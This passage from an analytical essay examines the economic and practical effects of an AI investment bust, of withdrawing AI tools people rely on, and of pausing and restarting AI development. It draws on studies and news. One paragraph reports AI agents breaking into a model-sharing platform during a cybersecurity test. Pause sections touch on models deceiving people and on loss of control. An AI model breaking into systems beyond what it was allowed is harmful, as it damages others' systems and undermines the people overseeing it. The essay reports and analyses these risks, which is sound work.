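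In September 2026, the credit rating agency Fitch tested a harsher case in which American shares fell by 35 percent, shares elsewhere fell by 15 percent, and a loss of confidence also cut private investment in the United States. In this scenario, American output shrinks by 0.6 percent in 2027, instead of growing by 2.1 percent as in Fitch's main forecast, and world growth falls below 1 percent, according to The Tribune's *AI-driven market correction could push US into recession, global growth below 1%*. Shares take only six months to fall that far, and the loss of output peaks at about 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2027, according to the Taiwanese report *惠譽示警AI股市若劇烈修正 恐拖累美國及全球經濟成長* (方, 2026). Fitch calls the scenario a stress test and does not predict it.

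Even that result depends on Fitch's assumption that the Federal Reserve would cushion the economy by cutting interest rates by 3.25 percentage points. In early December 2026, with inflation at 3.8 percent, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates the following week. A crash would bring inflation down and make cuts easier, but the cuts might come late. An economist at Citi pointed out that in 2018 American shares fell about 20 percent before the Federal Reserve changed course.

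Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard thinks an AI bust could destroy $20 trillion of wealth and still cause only a mild downturn, according to Mint. Data centres employ few construction workers, and much of the lost spending would have gone to South Korea and Taiwan. Capital Economics, another research firm, estimates that a collapse in investment would take 0.3 percentage points off American growth and would not cause a recession by itself.

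Perkins and Fitch may disagree less than they seem to. American households hold about 55 trillion dollars in shares and funds, so a 35 percent fall would cost them about 19 trillion, close to Perkins's figure. And a 0.6 percent fall in output would be fairly mild compared with 2009, when American output shrank by about 2.6 percent.

Consumer spending also responds slowly to lost wealth. Oxford Economics finds that people typically take five quarters to adjust their spending fully after their wealth changes, so an abrupt fall in share prices leads to a more gradual fall in sales. This gives a central bank time to respond, although companies that need a new loan at the time are affected immediately.

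In a separate essay, Krugman writes that a burst AI bubble would almost certainly cause a recession, and probably a worse one than after the dot-com boom. He expects unemployment to stay high for several years even if the recession is short. The 2001 recession lasted only eight months, but unemployment kept rising until June 2003, and the number of jobs didn't return to its earlier peak until early 2005. Most of the harm in such a case comes from how long unemployment stays high, which a forecast for 2027 alone would leave out.

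A government could shorten the slump by spending more. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* reports that Krugman doubts the White House and Congress would agree on how to do it, while Furman thinks President Trump might want to send people cheques.

### Jobs that disappear in recessions

An investment bust could also change how fast AI replaces workers. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied routine jobs, such as bookkeeping and assembly work, which follow set steps that machines can learn. The share of Americans in these jobs fell between 1990 and 2017, and 88 percent of the decline came during recessions or within months of them, according to Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts* (2026). Most kinds of employment recover after a recession, but routine jobs mostly didn't come back.

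One explanation is that companies lose less business by reorganising when demand is low. Suppose an insurer could replace half its claims clerks with software, but the switch would disrupt its work for two months. In a good year, it would lose customers to rivals during the switch, so it keeps delaying it. In a recession, it has fewer claims to process and needs to cut costs anyway, so it installs the software and dismisses those clerks. When business recovers, it has no reason to rehire them.

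Some evidence supports this. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn compared online job advertisements from before and after the 2008 financial crisis. In the American cities hit hardest by the recession, employers raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, and those requirements were still higher in 2015. Firms that raised their requirements also tended to invest more in equipment, which is consistent with replacing routine work with machines.

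But routine jobs might also vanish in recessions for reasons largely unrelated to technology. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan found that middle-skill jobs, many of them routine, had always been more sensitive to recessions, partly because many are in manufacturing and construction, which shrink sharply in downturns. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. They reasoned that if technology caused slow recoveries in employment, other rich countries using the same technology should have had them too. They found no sign that jobs had begun to return more slowly outside the United States, even in industries with many routine tasks or many robots.

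Their study weakens the claim that automation explains why jobs were slow to return after American recessions, but it doesn't overturn the finding about when routine jobs disappeared in the United States. That finding is weak evidence about the next recession, because it rests on only three recessions and AI affects many office jobs that earlier machines couldn't do.

Furman still takes the possibility seriously, and told Krugman and Bernstein of a fear that companies that had laid people off because of AI would use a recession to avoid rehiring. "That terrifies me," Furman said. Harvard economist Gita Gopinath similarly warns in Harvard's *Economists weigh consequences of war, tariffs, AI* (2026) that a recession in the next few years could bring much larger job losses than those after 2008, when firms automated work instead of rehiring.

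The speed would matter even if the total number of lost jobs were the same. A company with 1,000 clerks that wants to employ 800 can do so in four years without dismissing anyone, if 5 percent of the original staff leave each year and it doesn't replace them. If it makes the same cut in one bad quarter, it has to dismiss nearly 200 people, who then look for work while other companies are also cutting staff. The payroll records described earlier suggest that American firms have so far adjusted to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people. A recession could lead them to lay off workers instead, and workers in declining occupations move to other kinds of work very slowly even in normal times.

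On the other hand, a bust could make AI less attractive to employers. Planet Money notes that companies in a downturn have less money to spend on new technology. AI developers that had been selling below cost might also have to raise their prices once investors stopped covering their losses. But an office can start using AI for a monthly fee, without buying the machinery earlier automation required, and a glut of unused chips would push prices down. Which effect would be stronger is uncertain.

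### Whether a bust would stop AI progress

Earlier busts slowed construction for a time but did not end the technology. Overbuilding on American railways contributed to a financial crash in 1873. Builders laid more than 7,000 miles of track in 1872 and fewer than 2,000 in 1875, but by 1880 the network was about a third larger than in 1873. After the dot-com crash of 2000, many telecoms companies went bankrupt and left behind cables that others could use cheaply. The share of American adults with broadband at home rose from about 3 percent in 2000 to nearly half in 2007.

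The AI boom would leave behind less lasting infrastructure than the telecom boom did. Much of the fibre-optic cable laid in 1999 was still useful twenty years later, but a chip bought in 2026 would wear out by about 2032. Companies could run existing models on the surplus chips for a few years, but would then have to buy new ones to keep the same capacity.

More people using a technology is also different from the technology getting better. Developers have improved AI partly by using more compute each year, and a bust would slow or even reverse that growth. How much this would slow progress depends on how much of the improvement comes from compute rather than better methods.

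A hypothetical example shows how much the split between compute and better methods matters. Suppose training compute doubles every year and better methods make each unit of it four times as useful, for a combined eightfold improvement a year. If a bust froze compute but methods kept improving at the same pace, the improvement would be fourfold a year, and progress that had taken 12 months would take 18. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and methods had only been doubling its usefulness, the same progress would take three years after the bust.

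The methods would probably improve more slowly, because researchers find better ones by running experiments, which need chips too. A developer that had lost its funding would also have to choose between using its chips for experiments and using them to earn money, either by renting them out or by serving customers.

The effect would differ greatly between companies. Alphabet could keep paying for research out of its advertising income, though it would have to cut back on new data centres. A developer that depends on investors to cover its losses might have to sell itself to a company like Alphabet, which could keep its researchers and models. A bust would therefore probably slow AI progress and concentrate it in fewer companies, but would be unlikely to stop it. When investment returned, developers might quickly make up the lost progress by using ideas that had built up in the meantime.

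Displaced workers could therefore face a recession and automation at the same time. Employers would still have the models that existed when the money ran out, and those models can already do much of the work people would lose in the recession.

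## Taking away AI that people already use

An investment bust would leave existing AI models running. If the models became unavailable, employers would have to do the work without them, which could be harder than it was before they had AI.

Reliance builds up gradually. Suppose an insurer buys an AI system to draft its letters. At first the clerks check every draft, but after a year of good ones they check less carefully and rarely write a letter themselves. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of specialists in lung procedures, calls these habits automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) and cognitive offloading (leaving the thinking to it). The insurer then stops replacing clerks who retire and ends its contract with the agency that sent extra staff in busy months, leaving few people to take over if the system fails.

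### How large a backlog builds up

An invented example shows what determines the damage. An office receives 100 cases a day, of which AI handles 60 and the staff 40. The staff once did all 100. If the AI disappears overnight, hiring and practice bring back the lost capacity at a rate of 10 cases a day each month. In the first month 60 cases a day go undone, in the second month 50, and so on until the staff can keep up again in the seventh. With 30 days in a month,

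backlog = 30 × (60 + 50 + 40 + 30 + 20 + 10) = 6,300 cases

If the office hears about the withdrawal in advance, it can start rebuilding while the AI is still there.

| Cases a day that AI handled | Notice | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 6,300 |
| 60 | Three months | 1,800 |
| 60 | Six months | None |
| 40 | None | 3,000 |
| 20 | None | 900 |

Tripling the AI's share from 20 to 60 cases a day makes the backlog seven times as large, because more cases pile up each day and for longer. Six months' notice prevents the backlog, but only if the staff start taking cases back straight away. If the office lets the AI do 60 cases a day until it is withdrawn, it still ends up with 6,300 undone cases.

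The backlog also lasts much longer than the staff shortage. Once the staff can handle 100 cases a day, they are only keeping up with new ones. If they work overtime to handle 10 more a day, clearing the backlog takes another 630 days, so the office is back to normal more than two years after the AI disappeared.

An office that never used AI would have no backlog. But the AI can still have been worth buying, because it saved money while it worked. If it saved 2 dollars a case, the office saved 43,200 dollars a year. If each delayed case costs 20 dollars to put right, the withdrawal costs 126,000 dollars. The office is then worse off than if it had never used AI only if it loses the AI within about three years of adopting it.

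These results depend on how fast the staff recover. If most of the experienced people have retired and capacity grows by only 5 cases a day each month, the backlog is 11,700 cases instead of 6,300. Nobody has measured that rate in a real office that lost its AI, but several withdrawals give some idea of what happens in the first days and weeks.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned on April 28. Programmers in Italy lost the tool overnight while programmers in nearby countries kept it, so researchers could compare the two groups.

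Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after the country banned ChatGPT. However, only about 2.4 percent of these users normally made a release on any given day, and their total activity on the site did not fall. Releases were back to normal by the third working day.

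People in Italy quickly looked for ways round the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and subsided over the next three. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, was about 9 percent higher that week than it would otherwise have been. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had released less because they were busy getting round the ban.

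*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first paper and did not reproduce its 50 percent figure. It analyzed more than 36,000 users and found no significant change in overall output in the first four working days. Users were about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or a request) on a given day, which was the only clear loss. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, although the effect then shrank. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's programming advice was often wrong at the time, and a beginner might have spent hours on a wrong answer. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect.

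Four days may be too short to see the effect on work that takes weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. Output in Italy was 6.4 percent lower during the four weeks of the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Programmers also took up fewer new programming languages during the ban, though that result is statistically weaker. The study also checked whether people had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that was still available. If they had, the ban should have done less harm in the languages Copilot supports, but the effects were similar in other languages.

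Compared with the week before the ban, output was about 8 percent lower in the first week, close to normal in the second and third, and about 7 percent lower in the fourth, so the weekly figures don't show steady adaptation. The two research teams also disagree about less experienced programmers. Bonabi and colleagues found that this group lost the most output, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that its output rose for a few days. The studies covered different time windows, which may explain the disagreement, but neither study is enough to determine whether it does.

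The ban also seems to have hurt the work of financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts, and their forecasts became less accurate. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked as if AI had helped write them.

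The output loss was small, about 6 percent, because ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began. Hardly anyone had stopped practising their work or dismissed the people who could do it. In the invented office, this is like losing an AI that handled perhaps 6 cases a day while the staff still knew how to do all 100. The ban is good evidence about the effects of losing a new and rather unreliable tool, but much weaker evidence about losing the far more capable systems of late 2026.

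### What happens during outages

Outages happen more often than bans and affect a whole service at once. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023 in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* Trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 percent below average during the outages, according to SMU, the Singapore university where two of the researchers work. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) found a similar drop of 5.6 percent in trading by individual investors. These results show that many investors were using ChatGPT, but they don't show that the outages harmed them, since an investor who waits until the afternoon to buy a share may lose nothing.

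More recent outages had a larger effect on work that depends on AI. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 AI outages in 2025 and 2026 and compared them with the activity of traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain, who write programs that automatically profit from price differences between exchanges. The blockchain records both the release of a new program and every trade it makes, so Wu could distinguish building software from using it.

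On the day of an eight-hour outage at a major AI provider, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67 percent of its usual level. Two days later it was at 66 percent, and it rebounded on the third day. Wu attributes the second dip to the time it takes to write and test a program, because the outage interrupted work on programs planned for release a day or two later. On Base, a related blockchain, the drop two days after an outage was only 12 percent. The same traders released other kinds of software at an unchanged rate, so a general internet fault is an unlikely explanation.

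Trading programs that were already running mostly carried on as usual. They don't use AI models while trading, because they have to decide within milliseconds and a request to a model takes several seconds. (One type of trade, which sells off the collateral of borrowers in trouble, became rarer during outages, and Wu could not explain why.) A business that uses AI to write its software can therefore keep serving customers through an outage and fall behind only on new work, but one whose product sends every customer's question to an AI model stops immediately.

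In an eight-hour outage, a programmer loses a day's work or less, and everyone expects the service to return by evening. People therefore have no reason to hire staff or relearn a task, so we can learn from outages how much people use AI, but very little about how they would cope without it for a year.

### Whether people lose the skill

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI can mark growths on the live video. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. One measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

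In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before and after their centres introduced it. The doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. At those rates, they would find growths in 60 fewer patients per thousand.

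The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and AI may not have caused all of it. Nobody assigned the examinations to periods at random, so the patients examined without AI after it arrived may have differed from the earlier ones. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, said in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to forget how to recognise a growth. The doctors may have kept the skill but become less watchful after getting used to a machine prompting them, in which case they might recover quickly without it.

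A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured skill by counting the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

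| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI. After the AI was taken away, their rate still looked higher than before they had used it, but the difference disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. Some doctors whose rates were low from the start did few of the later examinations, which raised the group's average. There was therefore no sign in the trial that the doctors had learned from the AI or lost skill by using it.

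The Norwegian result weakens the Polish one but doesn't overturn it. AI didn't help the experienced doctors in Norway find more growths, so they had little reason to start relying on it. The trial also ignored growths smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline in doctors' ability to spot very small adenomas. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* points out that much of AI's benefit comes from detecting these. And three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer after the AI was gone.

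People can also keep what they learn from using AI. Wu cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of customer-support workers who used an AI assistant that suggested replies. After several months, the workers kept most of their added speed when the assistant was down. Similarly, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring.

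The way people use AI may explain some of the difference. A support worker who edits and sends suggested replies sees hundreds of good answers a week, while a doctor who waits for a box to appear on the screen gets less practice at searching. If that is right, skills will fade fastest where AI does the whole task and people see only the result. But everyone in these studies learned their job before AI arrived. Someone who has never done the job without AI would have no earlier skills to fall back on, and there are no good measurements of how long they would take to learn to work without it.

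### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice, abruptly in 2025 and with notice in 2026. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with little or no warning, according to 9to5Mac's *PSA*. Many users preferred GPT-4o's warmer tone. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression.

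OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon announced that the model would return. Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored* reproduces a report that puts the reversal on Sunday, August 10, after 72 hours. (Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says it took 24.)

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model after an earlier removal because some paying users needed more time to move tasks such as brainstorming to another one. Techzine reports that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o by the time of the announcement. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement this time, and Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* describes some users as mourning it.

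Fifteen days is a short notice period, and it probably wasn't the main reason the second withdrawal succeeded. Users had known since August that the model might go, so the six months between the two dates largely served as a notice period, even though nobody had announced them as one. During that time, newer models improved and almost everyone moved.

The remaining 0.1 percent was still a large number of people, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. They were also probably the most attached to the model, and extra time may not help someone who doesn't want a substitute. How much harm either withdrawal did is unknown, because the evidence consists of complaints and usage figures. A very popular complaint is evidence that many people were upset, but not of how they were doing a month later.

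### The US government and Anthropic

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the technology of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported that the order told agencies to "immediately cease" all use but gave them six months to phase it out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, added that no military contractor could do any business with the company, effective immediately. National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* noted that no formal order yet required contractors to stop, and advised them to find out where they used Claude and prepare to do without it.

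Agencies that could easily stop using Claude didn't wait six months. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff almost at once that it was disabling Claude. It had given all of them access only in December, under a deal that cost each agency one dollar for a year, so they had less than three months to become dependent on it.

The Pentagon needed much longer. Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems, and officials admitted that removing it would be complicated, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. More than three months later, the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that the department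 did not confirm it had stopped using Anthropic's products until October, eight months after the order.

In August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the wider restrictions on its business with the government, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's own ban by two votes to one. An agency that had spent the summer replacing Claude could not have known whether the replacement would turn out to be necessary.

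The six-month phase-out period did not guarantee continued access either. In June, about two months before it was due to end, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Earlier that month, Anthropic had said it would disable Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, for all customers because the government had imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Even a customer with a valid contract and no part in any dispute could have lost both models at once.

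These events fit the backlog example in one respect, because the organisation that relied on the AI most deeply took the longest to leave. But they don't test it, since no one has published figures on work that agencies delayed or did badly, and much of the Pentagon's use was secret. Agencies could also switch to another company's model, which made this a much smaller stop than losing AI altogether.

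### The comparison with solar geoengineering

Climate scientists have studied this kind of problem for longer. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight, for example by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. It would offset the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If the spraying stopped, that warming would return quickly, which scientists call termination shock.

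Suppose the particles are masking one degree of warming that built up over fifty years. If the spraying stops and that degree returns within ten years, farmers and wildlife have to adapt to a tenth of a degree of warming a year, five times the rate without any geoengineering. The longer the spraying had gone on while emissions continued, the more warming would return. Reliance on AI grows in a similar way, with lost skills and cancelled backups corresponding to the masked warming.

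Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, reply that people could avoid the shock fairly easily. They argue that if a few powerful countries ran the system together and kept spare equipment, only the most extreme catastrophes could stop it for long. A single country couldn't end it if others were able to continue, and the others would have a strong motive to continue. They would also have time to resume the flights, because the particles' effect would last for some months after the last one. McSweeney (2018), in *Solar geoengineering*, reports Parker and Irvine's view that earlier work had significantly overestimated the risk.

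Not everyone accepts this. In *'Termination shock'* (2026), an article in The Guardian, the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert, Julia Slingo, Michael Mann and Valérie Masson-Delmotte urged readers to trust expert warnings about geoengineering's risks. Parker and Irvine show that countries could maintain a backup. Whether they would still pay for spare aircraft after forty years without an interruption depends on politics, and there is no experience to judge by.

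Their reply works less well for AI. Mechanics can keep a spare aircraft usable, but people keep a skill only by using it. An office that wants its clerks as a backup has to keep giving them cases that AI could do more cheaply, and a competitor that doesn't do this will have lower costs. A second AI supplier is a cheaper backup and would have helped the Pentagon, but it is useless if a long power cut or a new law stops both suppliers. An AI service can also stop within seconds, so there is no grace period of several months.

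Parker and Irvine also assume that anyone who could stop the spraying would suffer from the resulting warming. With AI, the people who decide on a withdrawal often suffer little of the harm. Italy's regulator left programmers without ChatGPT, and OpenAI's managers took GPT-4o away from users who confided in it. It is therefore harder to count on everyone sharing a strong motive to keep the system going.

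## Halting AI development and starting again

When people lose an AI system they rely on, they have problems immediately. A pause in AI development would leave existing models running, so most people might hardly notice when it began. Critics of a pause worry more about what would happen when it ended.

### How an overhang builds up

If companies stopped training stronger models, chipmakers would still improve their chips and researchers would still have new ideas. These unused advances would accumulate into what AI researchers call an overhang, and developers could use all of them at once when the pause ended.

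The AI researcher Nora Belrose thinks AI would improve in a sudden jump after a pause, because computing power would have become cheaper in the meantime, and that this jump might lead to a fast takeoff. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, quotes her argument. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued through a pause, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could then train far stronger models as soon as the pause ended, without spending more than before.

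Falling chip prices matter little in a short pause, because after two years the same money buys only 1.7 times as much computing power. But companies also buy more chips every year, and researchers find methods that get more out of each one. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that better methods make compute about six times as useful each year.

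Suppose the compute available for training also grows 2.5-fold a year. One year of ordinary progress is then a 15-fold gain (2.5 × 6). If training stops for two years and everything else continues,

stored gain = 2.5² × 6² = 6.25 × 36 = 225

Stopping other work as well leaves less in store:

| What stops for two years | Gain in store at the end |
|---|---|
| Training only | 225-fold |
| Training and the growth in chips | 36-fold |
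| Training and research on methods | 6.25-fold |
| All three | None |
| Nothing, but training goes at half pace | 15-fold |

At half pace, developers take two years to make one year's ordinary progress. In that time they use one 15-fold gain and leave another unused. So slowing down also creates an overhang, though a much smaller one than stopping does.

A 225-fold gain means two years' worth of the progress people are already used to, not AI that is 225 times as capable. That figure is an upper limit, because researchers need large training runs to find out which methods work, and companies that can't train would probably buy fewer chips. If methods improved at half their usual pace during the pause, the stored gain would be about 38-fold.

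### The same level, all at once

Without the pause, developers would have made the same 225-fold gain by the end of the two years, so the pause doesn't make AI more capable than it would otherwise have been. If they needed six months after the pause to train models that used the whole gain, they would make two years of progress in half a year, four times the usual pace. But people would have had two years without the stronger models, which is a benefit if those models are dangerous for as long as they are in use.

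The regulator from the section on simple models closes its lag at a rate of 50 percent a year and fails if the lag exceeds 3 units, where one unit is a year of ordinary AI progress. With no pause, the lag stays at 2 units. During a two-year pause the regulator cuts the lag to 0.7 units, but then two years of progress arrive at once and the lag jumps to 2.7. After a three-year pause it would jump to 3.4, and the regulator would fail. In this model the time to catch up offsets only part of the jump, so a pause that ends abruptly is worse than no pause.

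A jump would also skip the models in between, and people might have learned from their failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt, and the attack did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could have caused a catastrophe. If a pause had begun in 2025, much stronger systems might have carried out the first break-in of this kind after the pause ended.

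### Using up the potential early

Some people conclude that AI should advance faster now so that it advances more slowly later. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists this claim, without endorsing it, among the reasons people gave for not slowing AI.

Suppose a developer spends 1 billion dollars on its largest training run and could raise at most 64 billion. It can quadruple its spending every year for three years, and after that it has to rely on cheaper chips and better methods. If it instead spends the 64 billion today, it makes the whole increase in spending while methods are still poor. When someone later finds a much better method, the developer can't also multiply its spending by 64.

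The argument works only if developers draw on a fixed stock of money and ideas, but early success tends to enlarge that stock. Investors paid for the data centres of 2025 and 2026 largely because earlier models had done so well. AI can also speed up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Even at the low end of the range, earlier progress in AI had sped up later progress.

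Grace also mentions a version that doesn't need a fixed stock. If safety research is most useful just before developers build a dangerous system, the best plan might be to get as close as possible to building one and then stop. But that requires people to recognise the danger point before they pass it, and to stop when the commercial rewards for continuing are greatest.

### Replies to the overhang argument

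PauseAI calls an overhang a serious concern, though it thinks there are strong arguments that one is unlikely. It wants the pause to cover improvements in chips and methods as well as training. It would end the pause only when people know how to build advanced AI safely, rather than after a fixed number of months.

If people really knew that, a fast restart would be much less likely to lead to loss of control. Many people could still lose their jobs at once, and a government might lift the pause early, for instance after an election or during a war. PauseAI also mentions Nick Bostrom's worry that fear of AI could grow until a pause became permanent and people never got the benefits. In response, PauseAI proposes stating in advance what would allow development to resume.

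Another reply is to lift the pause in steps. In the regulator example this works very well, but only if developers catch up very slowly or never fully catch up. If they resume at the old pace after two years, the lag climbs from 0.7 back towards 2 and never exceeds it. But AI then stays two years behind where it would have been, and companies would push to make up the lost time. If developers went at double pace until they had caught up, the lag would reach 2.8, slightly more than after a sudden jump, because they would be making new progress while working through the backlog.

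The most important reply is that safety researchers could use the time. Belrose doubted this, because researchers had made little headway before they had capable models to study. Amodei takes a similar view of the 2023 proposals. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their risks was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. But Amodei thinks current models are extremely useful for safety research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

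The objection that researchers would have nothing to study during a pause is now much weaker, but what they learn from today's models may not hold for models built after two more years of progress. PauseAI therefore wants a way to approve some training runs, so that researchers can learn from somewhat larger systems if their developers can show they are safe. That would also make the eventual restart less abrupt.

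### Enforcement and rivals

Large training runs are hard to hide. PauseAI points out that they need huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and special buildings, and that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control much of the supply chain for chips. It thinks groups other than governments would need at least ten years longer than the big technology companies to gather enough chips in secret.

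Methods are harder to control than chips because, as PauseAI concedes, software is harder to trace than hardware. A researcher can test an idea on a few chips and email it to a colleague. Yet methods account for far more of the stored gain in the example above, 36-fold compared with 6.25-fold for chips. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has also written that better methods have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. A halt on chips alone, which governments could enforce most easily, would therefore leave most of the overhang in place.

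Better methods also weaken any fixed limit on training. PauseAI would pause general models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If methods improve sixfold a year, then after two years a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model with 10²⁵ / 36, or about 3 × 10²³, operations, well below the limit. PauseAI would also cover models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, but admits that a model's abilities are hard to predict before training.

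Someone would have to make countries comply with a halt. PauseAI proposes a treaty backed by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military intervention. Belrose has argued that a world body strong enough to enforce a global halt could become a permanent tyranny. Treaty inspections like those for nuclear material would need much less central power, but inspectors would find it easier to count chips than to monitor researchers' ideas.

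If only some countries stop, the others may overtake them. Suppose the leading country is nine months ahead and halts for two years, while its rival continues at the same pace. The rival draws level after nine months and is 15 months ahead when the halt ends. This usual objection to stopping alone partly conflicts with the overhang argument, because a country with a large enough store of chips and methods to make a sudden jump after the halt can also catch up quickly. If it can't catch up quickly, the jump will be small. The country that stopped could still suffer from both losing its lead and a sudden jump if the rival did something irreversible while ahead, such as crippling the other country's networks, or if the two then raced each other at the faster pace.

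Grace replies that countries often hold back valuable technologies without a world government. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Scientists barely pursue human cloning anywhere, apparently without any explicit agreement between countries. These cases show that restraint is common, but a country loses little by falling behind in cloning. Governments expect AI to decide wars and economic competition, so nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and several countries built those. Grace also argues that a delay can be worthwhile even though it can't last forever.

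### Plateaus that nobody chose

AI progress could also stall by itself for a few years and then resume. Chips would keep improving during the stall, and anyone who found a better method could apply it to all of them.

Something like this happened with neural networks, which were out of favour for much of the decade before 2012. Graphics cards improved greatly in that time because people wanted better video games. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet on two of these cards and entered it in an image-recognition contest. Allowed five guesses per picture, it got about 15 percent of the pictures wrong, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Medicine has had long delays too. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but, as Grace recounts, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

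If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year through a three-year plateau, developers would have nearly 16 times as much when the new method arrived. They would have less if investors had lost interest and stopped paying for chips.

A plateau might leave people less prepared for development to resume than a deliberate pause would. A government that orders a pause can keep inspectors in place and set conditions for ending it. In a plateau, people may conclude that AI has peaked. Legislators might then drop their bills, companies might cut their safety teams, and students might choose other subjects. As with the weather posts on Twitter, a few quiet years could become people's idea of normal and make AI seem harmless.

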